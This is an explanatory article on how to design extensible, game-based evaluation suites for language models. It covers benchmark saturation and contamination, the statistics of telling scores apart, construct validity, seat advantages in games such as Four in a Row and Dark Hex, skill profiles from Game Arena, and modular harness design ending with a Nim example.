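# Designing extensible and game-based evaluation suites for language models

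## Why fixed benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. For a language model, a program that learns to write text from very large amounts of it, the usual benchmark is a list of questions with known answers, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. Developers use these scores to track their progress, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators draw on them when writing rules. All of these uses require a benchmark that separates better models from worse ones. A fixed list of questions does this for a time, then becomes steadily less effective. The reasons are partly statistical and partly practical, and most of them apply to games as much as to questions.

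### The parts of a test suite

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests with common rules for running and scoring them. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is about as simple as such a test can be. Each problem is one instance, or concrete test case. The model reads the problem and writes an answer, and a program marks it right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key.

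A game also needs an environment, the program that keeps track of the board and applies each move. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) runs a suite of ten games on Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform where language models play against each other. One of the games is Four in a Row, in which two players take turns dropping counters into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four counters wins. The environment shows the model the current state, accepts a column number as the model's action, drops the counter, checks for a line of four and returns the next state. Most turn-based games work this way. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 126 small games written by a language model, and the code for each has the same four parts: a list of possible actions and functions that apply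 an action, print the state as text and list the legal moves.

An instance of Four in a Row is a starting position and a choice of who moves first. An episode is one complete play from that position to the end. Games and their instances are worth keeping separate in the code as well as in the vocabulary. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) do this in clembench, their suite of conversational games, which they describe in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*. For example, Taboo is a game, and one target word with its list of forbidden words is an instance, so anyone can add new words without changing the rules.

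A language model only reads and writes, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to present the board and pass on its moves. The harness also supplies prompts, memory and tools. Harnesses differ in ways that affect the score. For example, when a model outputs an illegal move, Verma and colleagues' harness prompts it again, but a stricter one could count the episode as lost.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when test material, or close copies of it, appears in a model's training data. MATH-500 has both problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result in the 2021 paper that introduced its questions was 6.9%, from GPT-2. In the more recent table in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the five leading models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and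 the paper's notes on the benchmark list contamination as a known issue.

### Limits built into a fixed suite

A fixed suite has a finite number of problems, which limits how small a difference it can measure. Each problem on MATH-500 is worth 0.2 points, and the gap between the best and fifth-best models is one point, or five problems. Developers also reuse the same 500 problems every time they test a new version of a model. Repeatedly picking the version that scores best fits the model to those problems, even if none of them enters the training data.

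The instances also cover a fixed range of difficulty, and models master the easy ones first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how easy items stop being informative early and the share of informative items shrinks as the benchmark ages. An item that every leading model answers correctly adds the same amount to each of their scores. If this is true of 400 of a suite's 500 problems, only the other 100 can separate those models, but the suite still costs as much to run.

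The common answer is to make benchmarks very hard at release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark comes out, and treats one on which the best model starts at 80% as already obsolete. It also reports the view of Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that even a threefold improvement would leave today's models at zero. Harder questions keep a benchmark useful for longer, but a benchmark can't distinguish between models when they all fail it, any more than when they all pass. A suite built on Press's rule would therefore show no differences between models in its first months.

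Games can have a ceiling too. Four in a Row is solved, and the player who moves first can always force a win on the standard board. If two models had both learned perfect play, their results would depend only on who started. Language models are nowhere near this point in chess, but a suite of only small solved games would eventually stop being informative, much as a fixed list of questions does.

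The most often mentioned limit of fixed benchmarks is public exposure. Questions on the open web get into training data through copies, discussions and solution pages, whether or not developers want them there. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and others that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite Deng and others, who found that models could fill in missing parts of real test questions with an accuracy that is hard to explain unless they had seen the originals.

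Wrong answer keys also make a benchmark less informative as models improve. If 2 keys in a set of 100 are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 98%. The faulty items also make up a growing share of the remaining failures. For a model that fails both, they are a fifth of its failures at a score of 90% and half at 96%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, had this problem. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models failed most often had checks that rejected working solutions. Where answers are free-form, a score above the true ceiling suggests that the model has seen the answer keys, because it is unlikely to reproduce a wrong key otherwise.

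A fixed suite also keeps its original format. Each MATH-500 problem is a single prompt with one short answer. Many models now work as agents, taking many steps in a row, using tools and checking their own results, and adding problems in the old format would not measure how well they do this. If the harness allows only a fixed number of steps or offers no tools, the score will in time reflect those restrictions more than the model's ability.

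A budget for upkeep would deal with most of these problems, but few suites have one. Researchers earn grants and publications for new benchmarks, while somebody still has to pay to run each new model. Verma and colleagues spent $6 to put the small model GPT-4o-mini through their games and $2,547 for o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it moves. Tournaments cost more as models are added, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 20 models make 190. When nobody pays, public tables of results go out of date, and Akhtar and colleagues found many that left out newly released models.

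### The arithmetic of saturation

The number of instances a suite needs depends on how high the models score. If a model answers a share p of n instances correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 instances and a score of 95%, this is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 points. A rough 95% confidence interval then runs from 91% to 99%, so another model's score of 97% would fall well inside it.

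The number of instances needed to tell two scores apart follows from the same formula. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and to ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. The requirement for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing scores of 95% and 97% requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 1,500 instances per model. A suite of 100 instances would detect the difference in only about one comparison in nine.

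| Scores to tell apart | Gap in points | Instances per model |
|---|---|---|
| 43.4% and 56.6% | 13.2 | about 220 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 | about 430 |
| 95% and 97% | 2 | about 1,500 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 | about 4,700 |

In both the top row and the 95%-against-97% row, the better model's odds of answering correctly are 1.7 times those of the weaker one. On instances of medium difficulty, this advantage produces a 13-point gap in accuracy, which 220 instances are enough to detect. Near the ceiling, it produces only a 2-point gap, which takes nearly seven times as many instances to detect. Chance variation is also smaller near the ceiling, but the gaps between models shrink faster. This is the practical reason to change a suite's difficulty before adding more instances.

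Models usually answer the same questions, so their results can be compared question by question. This takes fewer questions than comparing overall scores if the models tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if two models score 95% and 97% and disagree on only 4% of the questions, about 780 questions are enough to tell them apart. Running the same 100 questions fifteen times gives less information than running 1,500 different ones, because repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't reduce the sampling error from using only 100 questions.

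### What sixty benchmarks show about lifespan

Akhtar and colleagues studied which benchmark properties are associated with early saturation. They read 61 reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks in them. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had clear rules and usable tables of results and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to cover missing types, such as multilingual tests. The final sample has 60 benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old.

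Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnated, and it may start to separate models again when a new kind of model comes along. An index of how hard the leading models are to tell apart is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, the gap is 1.0 point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

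By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those are above 0.9. This count is less reliable than the study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation, because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. For MATH-500, the study's formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points, which is large for a test of 500 problems. The formula uses the square root of the number of problems, in effect treating 500 as 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. With the ordinary formula, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which they would class as low. When they switched formulas, the ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class.

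The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. This combination looks like stagnation under the study's definition.

Benchmark age and test set size were most consistently linked to the index. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those older than five years, though this trend taken alone is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets saturate less. This is partly because the index divides by the standard error, which is smaller for larger sets, but the result also agrees with the arithmetic above.

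Several popular safeguards made no measurable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice ones, and varied wording did no better than templated questions. Multilingual benchmarks lost their apparent advantage once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for their being sixteen months younger on average. Private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, and the researchers reasonably warn against relying on secrecy alone, but their sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy does not help. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

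They advise designers to ensure that differences between models exceed the expected noise, refresh the material, publish uncertainty with every score, and decide before launch when to revise or retire the test. The last step takes the least effort and is probably the one most benchmarks lack.

### The Remote Labor Index as a sign of pace

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how long a benchmark that starts out hard stays hard. The benchmark consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The professionals who originally did them took 28.9 hours per project on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The team keeps 230 of the projects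 private to guard against contamination.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects, which is within the 0.1% to 10% range recommended for a launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and then 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

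The rise comes partly from stronger harnesses, which the Center for AI Safety had adopted for the runs that produced the 15.8%. Agents could operate more than 30 professional applications on a full desktop and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result until it accepted the work or the project's budget ran out ($50 for most models, $150 for Fable 5). The change was sensible, since a weak harness would have understated what the models could do, but the scores therefore reflect both the models and their harnesses.

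At 41.3%, the index is in its most useful range, but it may not stay there long. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in thirteen months, and another rise of the same size would take the best agent to about 95%. This calculation is not a forecast, but it suggests how long a benchmark that is difficult at launch can stay informative. Near 95%, disagreement among the judges would also limit how informative the index is, because they agree with one another in somewhat more than 94% of cases. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a suite of interactive games, have also risen, from under 1% to near 100%.

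Keeping such a benchmark going is expensive because people have to grade everything. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing human graders with an automated judge calibrated on older models. The judge's score for GPT-5.5 was 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and its score for Claude Opus 4.8 was 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A maintainer short of money could use a judge like this to see which model is ahead, but not to measure how much of the work a model can do.

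### Two causes of a high score

A model can score 97% because it has seen the test or because it has gained the ability the test measures, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this uncertainty as one reason for setting up Game Arena, since it can be hard to know whether models trained on internet data are solving a problem or remembering its answer. In an intermediate case, a model has trained on tasks similar to the test and gained a real skill, but one that may be much narrower than the score suggests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare some models to a student whose school has taught to the exam.

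Evaluators can check whether a model has memorised a benchmark by writing new instances of the same kind and difficulty and running the model on both sets. If it has memorised the old instances, it will score lower on the new ones. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 old and 140 new instances at the same error rates as before, which is practical for most suites. Matching the difficulty is harder. If the new instances are more difficult, every model's score will drop, whether or not it memorised the old ones, so it helps to include a model whose training ended before the old instances appeared. Difficulty is easier to match when a program generates the instances from one fixed recipe than when people write them by hand.

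High scores caused by exposure to the test call for a different repair than high scores caused by real ability. After exposure, the maintainer needs fresh instances and a way to keep them out of training data, but the old difficulty may still be right. If the ability is real, models will score 97% again on fresh instances of the same kind, so the suite needs harder tasks or stronger opponents. LiveBench changes its questions regularly, yet its five leading models were within 1.1 points of each other, so replacing questions did not keep the leaders' scores apart. It is also a mistake to respond to a leak by publishing harder questions, because those can leak in the same way.

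As Akhtar and colleagues point out, a high score that reflects real ability on a valid test shows that models can now do the task, which is worth knowing. Problems arise when people keep using the benchmark to rank models after its scores can no longer distinguish between them.

### What an extensible suite can change

An extensible suite lets its maintainers replace parts that are no longer informative without rebuilding everything. They can change the instances, tasks, opponents and scoring.

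Adding new instances is the smallest change and directly addresses exposure. Every game in clembench comes with an instance generator, and Schlangen and colleagues stress that nobody has to collect reference answers, because the game's rules determine whether a play succeeded. This also removes one source of wrong answer keys, though a bug in the rules can do similar harm. Verma and colleagues go further and define their benchmark as a process that produces games on demand, of which the 126 published games are a sample.

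New tasks extend the range of difficulty and can test abilities that the original format left out. In clembench, a simple new game takes as little as two or three hours to build, while a realistic one with a complex environment takes far longer. Question benchmarks can add tasks too, but often through new editions, such as the successive versions of ARC-AGI. The old and new scores then have no common scale unless someone provides one.

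Only games allow the opponent to be changed, and this is the strongest argument for including them. Google says that difficulty rises with the opponent's intelligence. A stronger player can replace the current opponent while the rules, the environment and the harness stay the same. For each of their games, Verma and colleagues trained several computer players and chose as the language models' opponent one that another of these players could beat. On average, the stronger player wins 91% of its episodes against the chosen opponent. If language models began to win too easily, a maintainer could switch to the stronger player.

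A benchmark's scoring can change while everything else stays fixed. The Remote Labor Index has reported two kinds of score from the beginning. One, the automation rate, barely distinguished the agents when they all scored between 0% and 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and say which came closer to completing it. They used these comparisons to compute Elo ratings, the measure of relative strength used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The ratings separate agents that both fail a project, and they can keep rising after agents overtake the professionals.

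## Choosing tasks and games, and checking what they measure

An extensible suite can include almost any game. Its designers should choose games based on the claim they want to make about models, because adding more games later won't correct a poor first choice. For example, a suite for choosing a negotiating agent needs different games from one for tracking progress in planning.

### Deciding what to cover

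Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. The paper divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claim its makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In a game suite, the phenomenon might be planning against an opponent, with Four in a Row as the task and the share of games won as the metric.

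Most of the benchmarks (78%) defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% described an ability made of several parts, which Bean and colleagues advise measuring separately. Designers should therefore write down what the ability includes, what it excludes and what its parts are before looking at any games. For example, "strategic reasoning" is too broad to guide the choice, while "choosing moves several turns ahead when both players see the whole board" includes chess but not poker.

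The second recommendation is to measure only the phenomenon. A game result also depends on whether the model can read the board notation, follow the rules and write its move in the required format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake isn't mistaken for bad reasoning. In a game suite, a simple test of these skills is to show the model a hundred positions and ask only for a legal move.

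Once there are results, correlations between tests provide a further check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions: tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A planning game should therefore rank models more like another planning test than like a test of factual knowledge. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for this approach over one that looks for evidence linking a score to its intended use. A suite needs both kinds of evidence if people will use its scores to choose a model for a job.

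### Arguments for and against games

The simplest argument for games is that their rules determine who won. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with scores from human or AI judges, who apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers.

Games also take many steps. A chess game on Game Arena lasts about 42 turns per side, so a model has to keep track of the position and recover from its own mistakes. The intermediate steps also provide information. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate each position and found that models were roughly even in the opening, but the gaps between them grew in the middle of the game.

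The third argument is that opponents adapt, but this depends on the format. In Game Arena's poker, two models play 100 hands in a row, see the full history and learn each other's cards after every hand, so they can adapt to each other. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 computer-generated betting games, with no memory from one deal to the next, and found no measurable benefit from reasoning about the opponent. A designer who wants to measure adaptation therefore needs repeated play.

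The main objection is that skill at a game can be very narrow. Google concedes that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model, though they can do nothing else. Google replies that language models are not built for any particular game, but this holds only as long as developers don't train them for the games in the suite. A better reply is to use many games. *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition* (2018) describes a contest that at first used a single game, where an agent stuck on one puzzle often could not go any further. The organisers later switched to 20 games, partly to stop competitors from tuning their agents to one. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the broadest proposal in *AI GAMESTORE*, which is to sample from all the games people have designed for each other. Within one family of games, a dozen may be enough. When Shadarevian and colleagues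 recalculated their 50-game ranking from random sets of 12 games, the median correlation with the original was 0.94.

Another objection is that models have read about the games. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, point out that most game benchmarks use popular games like chess, whose best strategies are widely available online. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that games are too complex to memorise, and they added a second chess mode that starts from one of 20 common openings. This widens the range of positions, but people have written most about the common openings. Shadarevian and colleagues have stronger evidence. Their games vary in how closely they resemble two small, well-studied forms of poker, and this resemblance did not predict how closely a game reproduced the overall ranking. They note that new games prevent a model from recalling a solution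 but still let it use general strategic knowledge, which is what they want to measure.

The objection that games have little to do with useful work is harder to answer. Google calls planning in a game analogous to the thinking needed in science and business, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention finance and supply chains. These are analogies, and Shadarevian and colleagues warn that results on well-known games may not carry over to deployment settings. Question benchmarks often have the same weakness, since fewer than 10% of those in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. A suite meant to measure ability at some kind of work should include some tasks taken from that work.

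### Solved games and seat advantages

Plomecka and colleagues chose Game Arena's ten games by first considering properties that anyone can check in the rules, such as whether players see everything, whether chance is involved, whether one player's gain is the other's loss, and whether players talk. They then considered which abilities players need under those rules. This order makes it harder to label a game "social reasoning" just because it sounds social.

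The rules also show which games need a correction. The first three columns below come from Plomecka and colleagues' table of game properties.

| Game | Solved? | Advantage of moving first | Correction or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Yes, first player wins | Decisive | Swap seats; retire when play is perfect |
| Checkers | Yes, a draw | None | Watch for a rising share of draws |
| Dots and Boxes | Some small boards | Depends on the board | Swap seats |
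| Chess | No | Small | Equal games with each colour |
| Lines of Action | Only smaller boards | Slight | Swap seats |
| Poker (two-player, no-limit) | No | None with duplicated hands | Replay each deal with seats swapped |
| Dark Hex | No | First mover won 61.6% of games | Swap seats |
| Bargaining | No | Small | Swap who proposes first |
| Word Association | Not applicable | Starting team has 9 words, the other 8 | Alternate the starting team |
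| Coin Game | Not applicable | None | None |

A solved game can still be a good test. Game Arena's 39 models span almost 1,000 Elo points in Four in a Row, so they are far from perfect play. If several models played perfectly, swapping seats would keep the contest fair, but they would split every pair of games, just as perfect checkers players would draw every game.

In Dark Hex, a model that always moved first would look about 82 Elo points stronger than an equal opponent. This estimate is 400 × log₁₀(0.616/0.384), using the odds of 0.616 to 0.384 from 2,424 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues keep seat advantage from distorting chess ratings by giving each model 20 games as White and 20 as Black against every opponent. In poker, where luck matters more, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped.

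Swapping seats is not always enough to measure skill fairly. In Werewolf, an eight-player game of secret roles, a model's win rate depends partly on the roles it receives, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate a separate skill for each role. In a game that strongly favors one seat, most swapped pairs end with one win each, which provides little evidence about skill. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore reject any generated game in which one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that produce a winner when both players move at random.

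### Rating the abilities a game demands

For the second stage, Plomecka and colleagues defined six abilities: search and planning, tactical reasoning about immediate threats and constraints, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, reasoning about other players, and language. Fifteen AI researchers from outside the author team rated how much each game requires each ability, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). Chess averaged 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language.

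The raters agreed fairly well overall. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.745. Agreement varied between games. All 15 researchers rated both chess and poker, but alpha was 0.81 for chess and 0.62 for poker. Raters also skipped games they didn't know. Only four rated Dark Hex (alpha 0.34) and only three rated the Coin Game (alpha 0.44), so the ratings are weak evidence of what these two games test.

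The ratings also show gaps in the suite. Word Association has a language rating of 4.56, and the next highest is 1.14 for Bargaining, so the suite's evidence about language comes almost entirely from one game. Some abilities are also hard to tell apart. Across the ten games, the average ratings for planning and tactical reasoning have a correlation of 0.92, and so do those for uncertainty and reasoning about other players. Good results in these games therefore can't show whether a model is good at planning or at tactics. Separating the two would take a game that requires one but not the other.

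### From game results to skill profiles

Plomecka and colleagues combine these ratings with match results to give each model a skill profile. For each game, they estimate the model's chance of beating each opponent and subtract 0.5, so that an even match counts as zero. They average these margins over opponents, multiply the average by each of the game's six ability ratings, and then average the products over the games the model has played.

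For example, suppose a model has a margin of +0.01 in chess and −0.01 in Word Association and plays no other games. Its planning score is (0.01 × 4.93 − 0.01 × 1.22)/2, or about +0.019. Its language score is (0.01 × 0.13 − 0.01 × 4.56)/2, or about −0.022.

The last step rescales each ability so that the lowest model scores 0 and the highest scores 1. Profiles are therefore relative to the pool of models. If three models have raw planning scores of 2, 5 and 8, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth model with a raw score of 14 is added, the first three scores become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, although those models play no differently. The raw scores are also margins against the other models, so a score of 1 means that a model is the best in the pool, not that it has mastered the ability.

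Profiles can show differences that an overall rating hides. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in Game Arena's first release. In head-to-head play, Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games of Checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, while Sol won 118 of 200 poker episodes. The ability labels explain only part of this difference, because Sol also won all eight chess games, and chess has the highest planning rating of any game.

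A profile can also hide a failure when strong results elsewhere outweigh it in the average. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top on all six abilities, yet it ranks last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a game rated 4 for planning, tactical and spatial reasoning. It wrote about 46,000 tokens (pieces of text) per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have failed to finish its turns rather than played badly, but its rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

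### Separating broken-off games from lost ones

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* makes this distinction with data from *TextArena* (2025), an open collection of text games in which models and people play each other. The data cover 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches. One part of the statistical model estimates the chance that a match ends early because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves. The other estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss if the match is completed. If opponents never break off a game themselves, a player's overall chance of winning is

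P(win) = P(game is completed) × P(win, if completed)

Suppose one model completes 95% of its games and wins half of those, while another completes 70% and wins 68% of those. Both win about 48% of all their games. The first needs to play better, while the second needs to follow the rules more reliably or have a better harness.

Such failures are common enough to change a ranking. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3-mini at low reasoning effort played 56 games against an opponent that moved at random. Only four ended in checkmate, about 16 ended because o3-mini failed to follow instructions, and most of the others reached the move limit. For the stronger o3, 38 of 41 games ended in checkmate. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that most of its random player's wins were forfeits, and that some models often forfeited even when given a list of legal moves.

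The penalty for a failure also varies between games. On Game Arena, a model that gives four illegal chess moves in a row loses the game. In poker, a second illegal action counts as a check or a fold, so the model may lose only that hand. A suite should therefore record why each episode ended, because a table of wins and losses doesn't show this.

The framework learns a small set of skills from the match results and uses the same skills in both of its parts. This requires no expert raters, but the skills have no names until somebody interprets them. They can also be used to predict performance on other tasks, such as mathematical problems. Separating reliability from playing strength makes these predictions easier to interpret, because a model that breaks off games may also lose marks in mathematics by ignoring the answer format.

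### How game results relate to other tests

Almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a broad range of models, because newer and larger models tend to do better at everything. A partial correlation removes the influence of a third measure, such as a general ranking. If r₁₂ is the correlation between two tests and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the general ranking, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

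Two tests can correlate strongly largely because each correlates with the general ranking. If their correlation is 0.80 and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the general ranking, their partial correlation after controlling for that ranking is only 0.28.

Shadarevian and colleagues' results pass this check. They built six new games, including a market and a negotiation, and compared ten models' strength on these games and on the original 50. The rank correlation was 0.95, and it was still 0.90 after they controlled for LMArena, a general ranking based on people's votes. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The new games came from the same software as the old ones, so the result shows that skill carries over between games but doesn't establish that it carries over to work.

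Comparisons of game scores with question benchmarks have given mixed results. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared games with 20 established benchmarks and found that scores on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban correlated strongly with mathematics and coding tests, and Candy Crush scores with coding tests. *lmgame-Bench* likewise reports that individual games align with core abilities of language models. However, *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that its suite of games had a correlation of at most 0.66 with any of nine existing benchmarks, and took this as a sign that the games measure something different.

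A low correlation can also come from noisy scores. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. If both reliabilities are 0.7, a true correlation of 0.94 appears as 0.66. Designers should run the same games twice and check that the results agree before concluding that a game measures a separate ability.

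There is little evidence on whether game ratings predict performance on real work. Six models have both a Game Arena rating and a human-graded score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.71, but with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the harness for the freelance projects changed between some of the scores. The four Claude models come in the same order on both measures, while the two OpenAI models rank higher in games than in freelance work. We would expect this pattern if general progress explained much of the correlation.

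### When a second game adds little

Two games are redundant if they rank the models in almost the same way. On Game Arena, six models are among the top seven in both Four in a Row and Lines of Action. Their order within this group is:

| Model | Four in a Row | Lines of Action | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
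| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Between Four in a Row and Lines of Action, only two models swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. That swap may be due to chance, since the two models' confidence intervals overlap in Lines of Action. Between Four in a Row and Bargaining, Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 0.77.

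Lines of Action adds almost nothing to Four in a Row for ranking these six leading models. It cost about $66,000 to run across the full pool of 39 models, compared with $16,000 for Bargaining. In the full pool, the correlation with Four in a Row is 0.81 for Lines of Action and 0.62 for Bargaining. Lines of Action is therefore less redundant there than among the six leaders, but Bargaining still adds more for less money. Designers can make this comparison before committing to a game by running a small pilot with models that cover the range of strength they care about.

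Redundant games can also distort the overall ranking. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of board games and 40% of negotiations. With one game of each kind, they tie. Adding a second, nearly identical board game raises X's average win rate to 53.3%, a lead of about 23 Elo points that comes entirely from the choice of games. Liu (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, showed that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to such redundancy. Plomecka and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their ranking, which gives all ten games equal weight. Five of those games are board games in which both players see everything.

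A maintainer can give two similar games half the weight each, or run only one and keep the other as a spare in case the first leaks or becomes too easy.

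## Building a suite whose parts can be changed separately

A modular suite keeps the game rules, prompts, model calls and scoring in separate pieces of code, so that a maintainer can change one without changing the rest. The quickest way to build a suite is to write one script per game that does all four jobs. This is fine for a single study, but a maintainer who later wants to add a model or correct a prompt has to edit every script.

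### Seven parts and one interface

The environment does only some of these jobs. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the part that updates the state and determines the player's observations and reward. A game suite also has to find moves in free text, call the models and keep records.

| Part | What it does | A reason to change it alone |
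|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Store the state, list the legal moves, apply a move | A larger board |
| Observation | Turns the state into text or an image | Testing models on pictures of the board |
| Move parser | Finds the move in the model's reply | A new model puts its moves in bold type |
| Referee | Runs the turns, handles illegal moves, declares the result | Allowing one more retry |
| Scorer | Turns finished episodes into numbers | A better measure of quality |
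| Model adapter | Sends the prompt to a model and returns its reply | A new provider |
| Logs | Store every state, reply and result | Recording the cost of each turn |

Separating the rules from the observation matters most when players have hidden information. In poker, the rules code stores both players' cards, while the observation must leave out the opponent's. If the same code applies the rules and produces the observation, a small mistake can reveal the opponent's cards to the model.

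An interface is the fixed set of functions through which the parts of a suite exchange information. It can be very small. In TextArena, an agent only has to accept a string and return a string (Guertler, 2025, *textarena 0.7.4*). Another suite, Game Reasoning Arena, requires three functions for each new game, which reset the game, apply an action and list the legal actions.

With a shared interface, developers connect each game and each model once, and any model can then play any game. The documentation of clemcore, the framework that runs clembench's games, lists 26 games and 215 models. Connecting each pair separately would take 26 × 215 = 5,590 connections. The shared interface reduces this to 26 + 215 = 241, and a new model adds one connection instead of 26. The actual work is smaller still, because the models share 14 backends, each of which handles one provider or type of server. To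 add a model on an existing backend, a user can write an entry with just two fields, the model's name and the backend.

The same separation also helps when adding languages to a suite. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) adapted 14 clembench games from English to 29 other languages by changing the prompts, parsing rules, feedback messages and word lists, but not the game logic.

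The interface is the hardest part to change because every game depends on it. The February 2024 update to the clembench framework required a guide for people whose games used the original version. It's therefore better to start with a small interface and add optional functions than to start with a large one and revise it.

### Adding Nim

Nim is a good first game for a new suite because its rules are short and its perfect strategy is known. Players take turns choosing a heap of counters and removing at least one counter from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The example here has three heaps, A, B and C, with 3, 4 and 5 counters.

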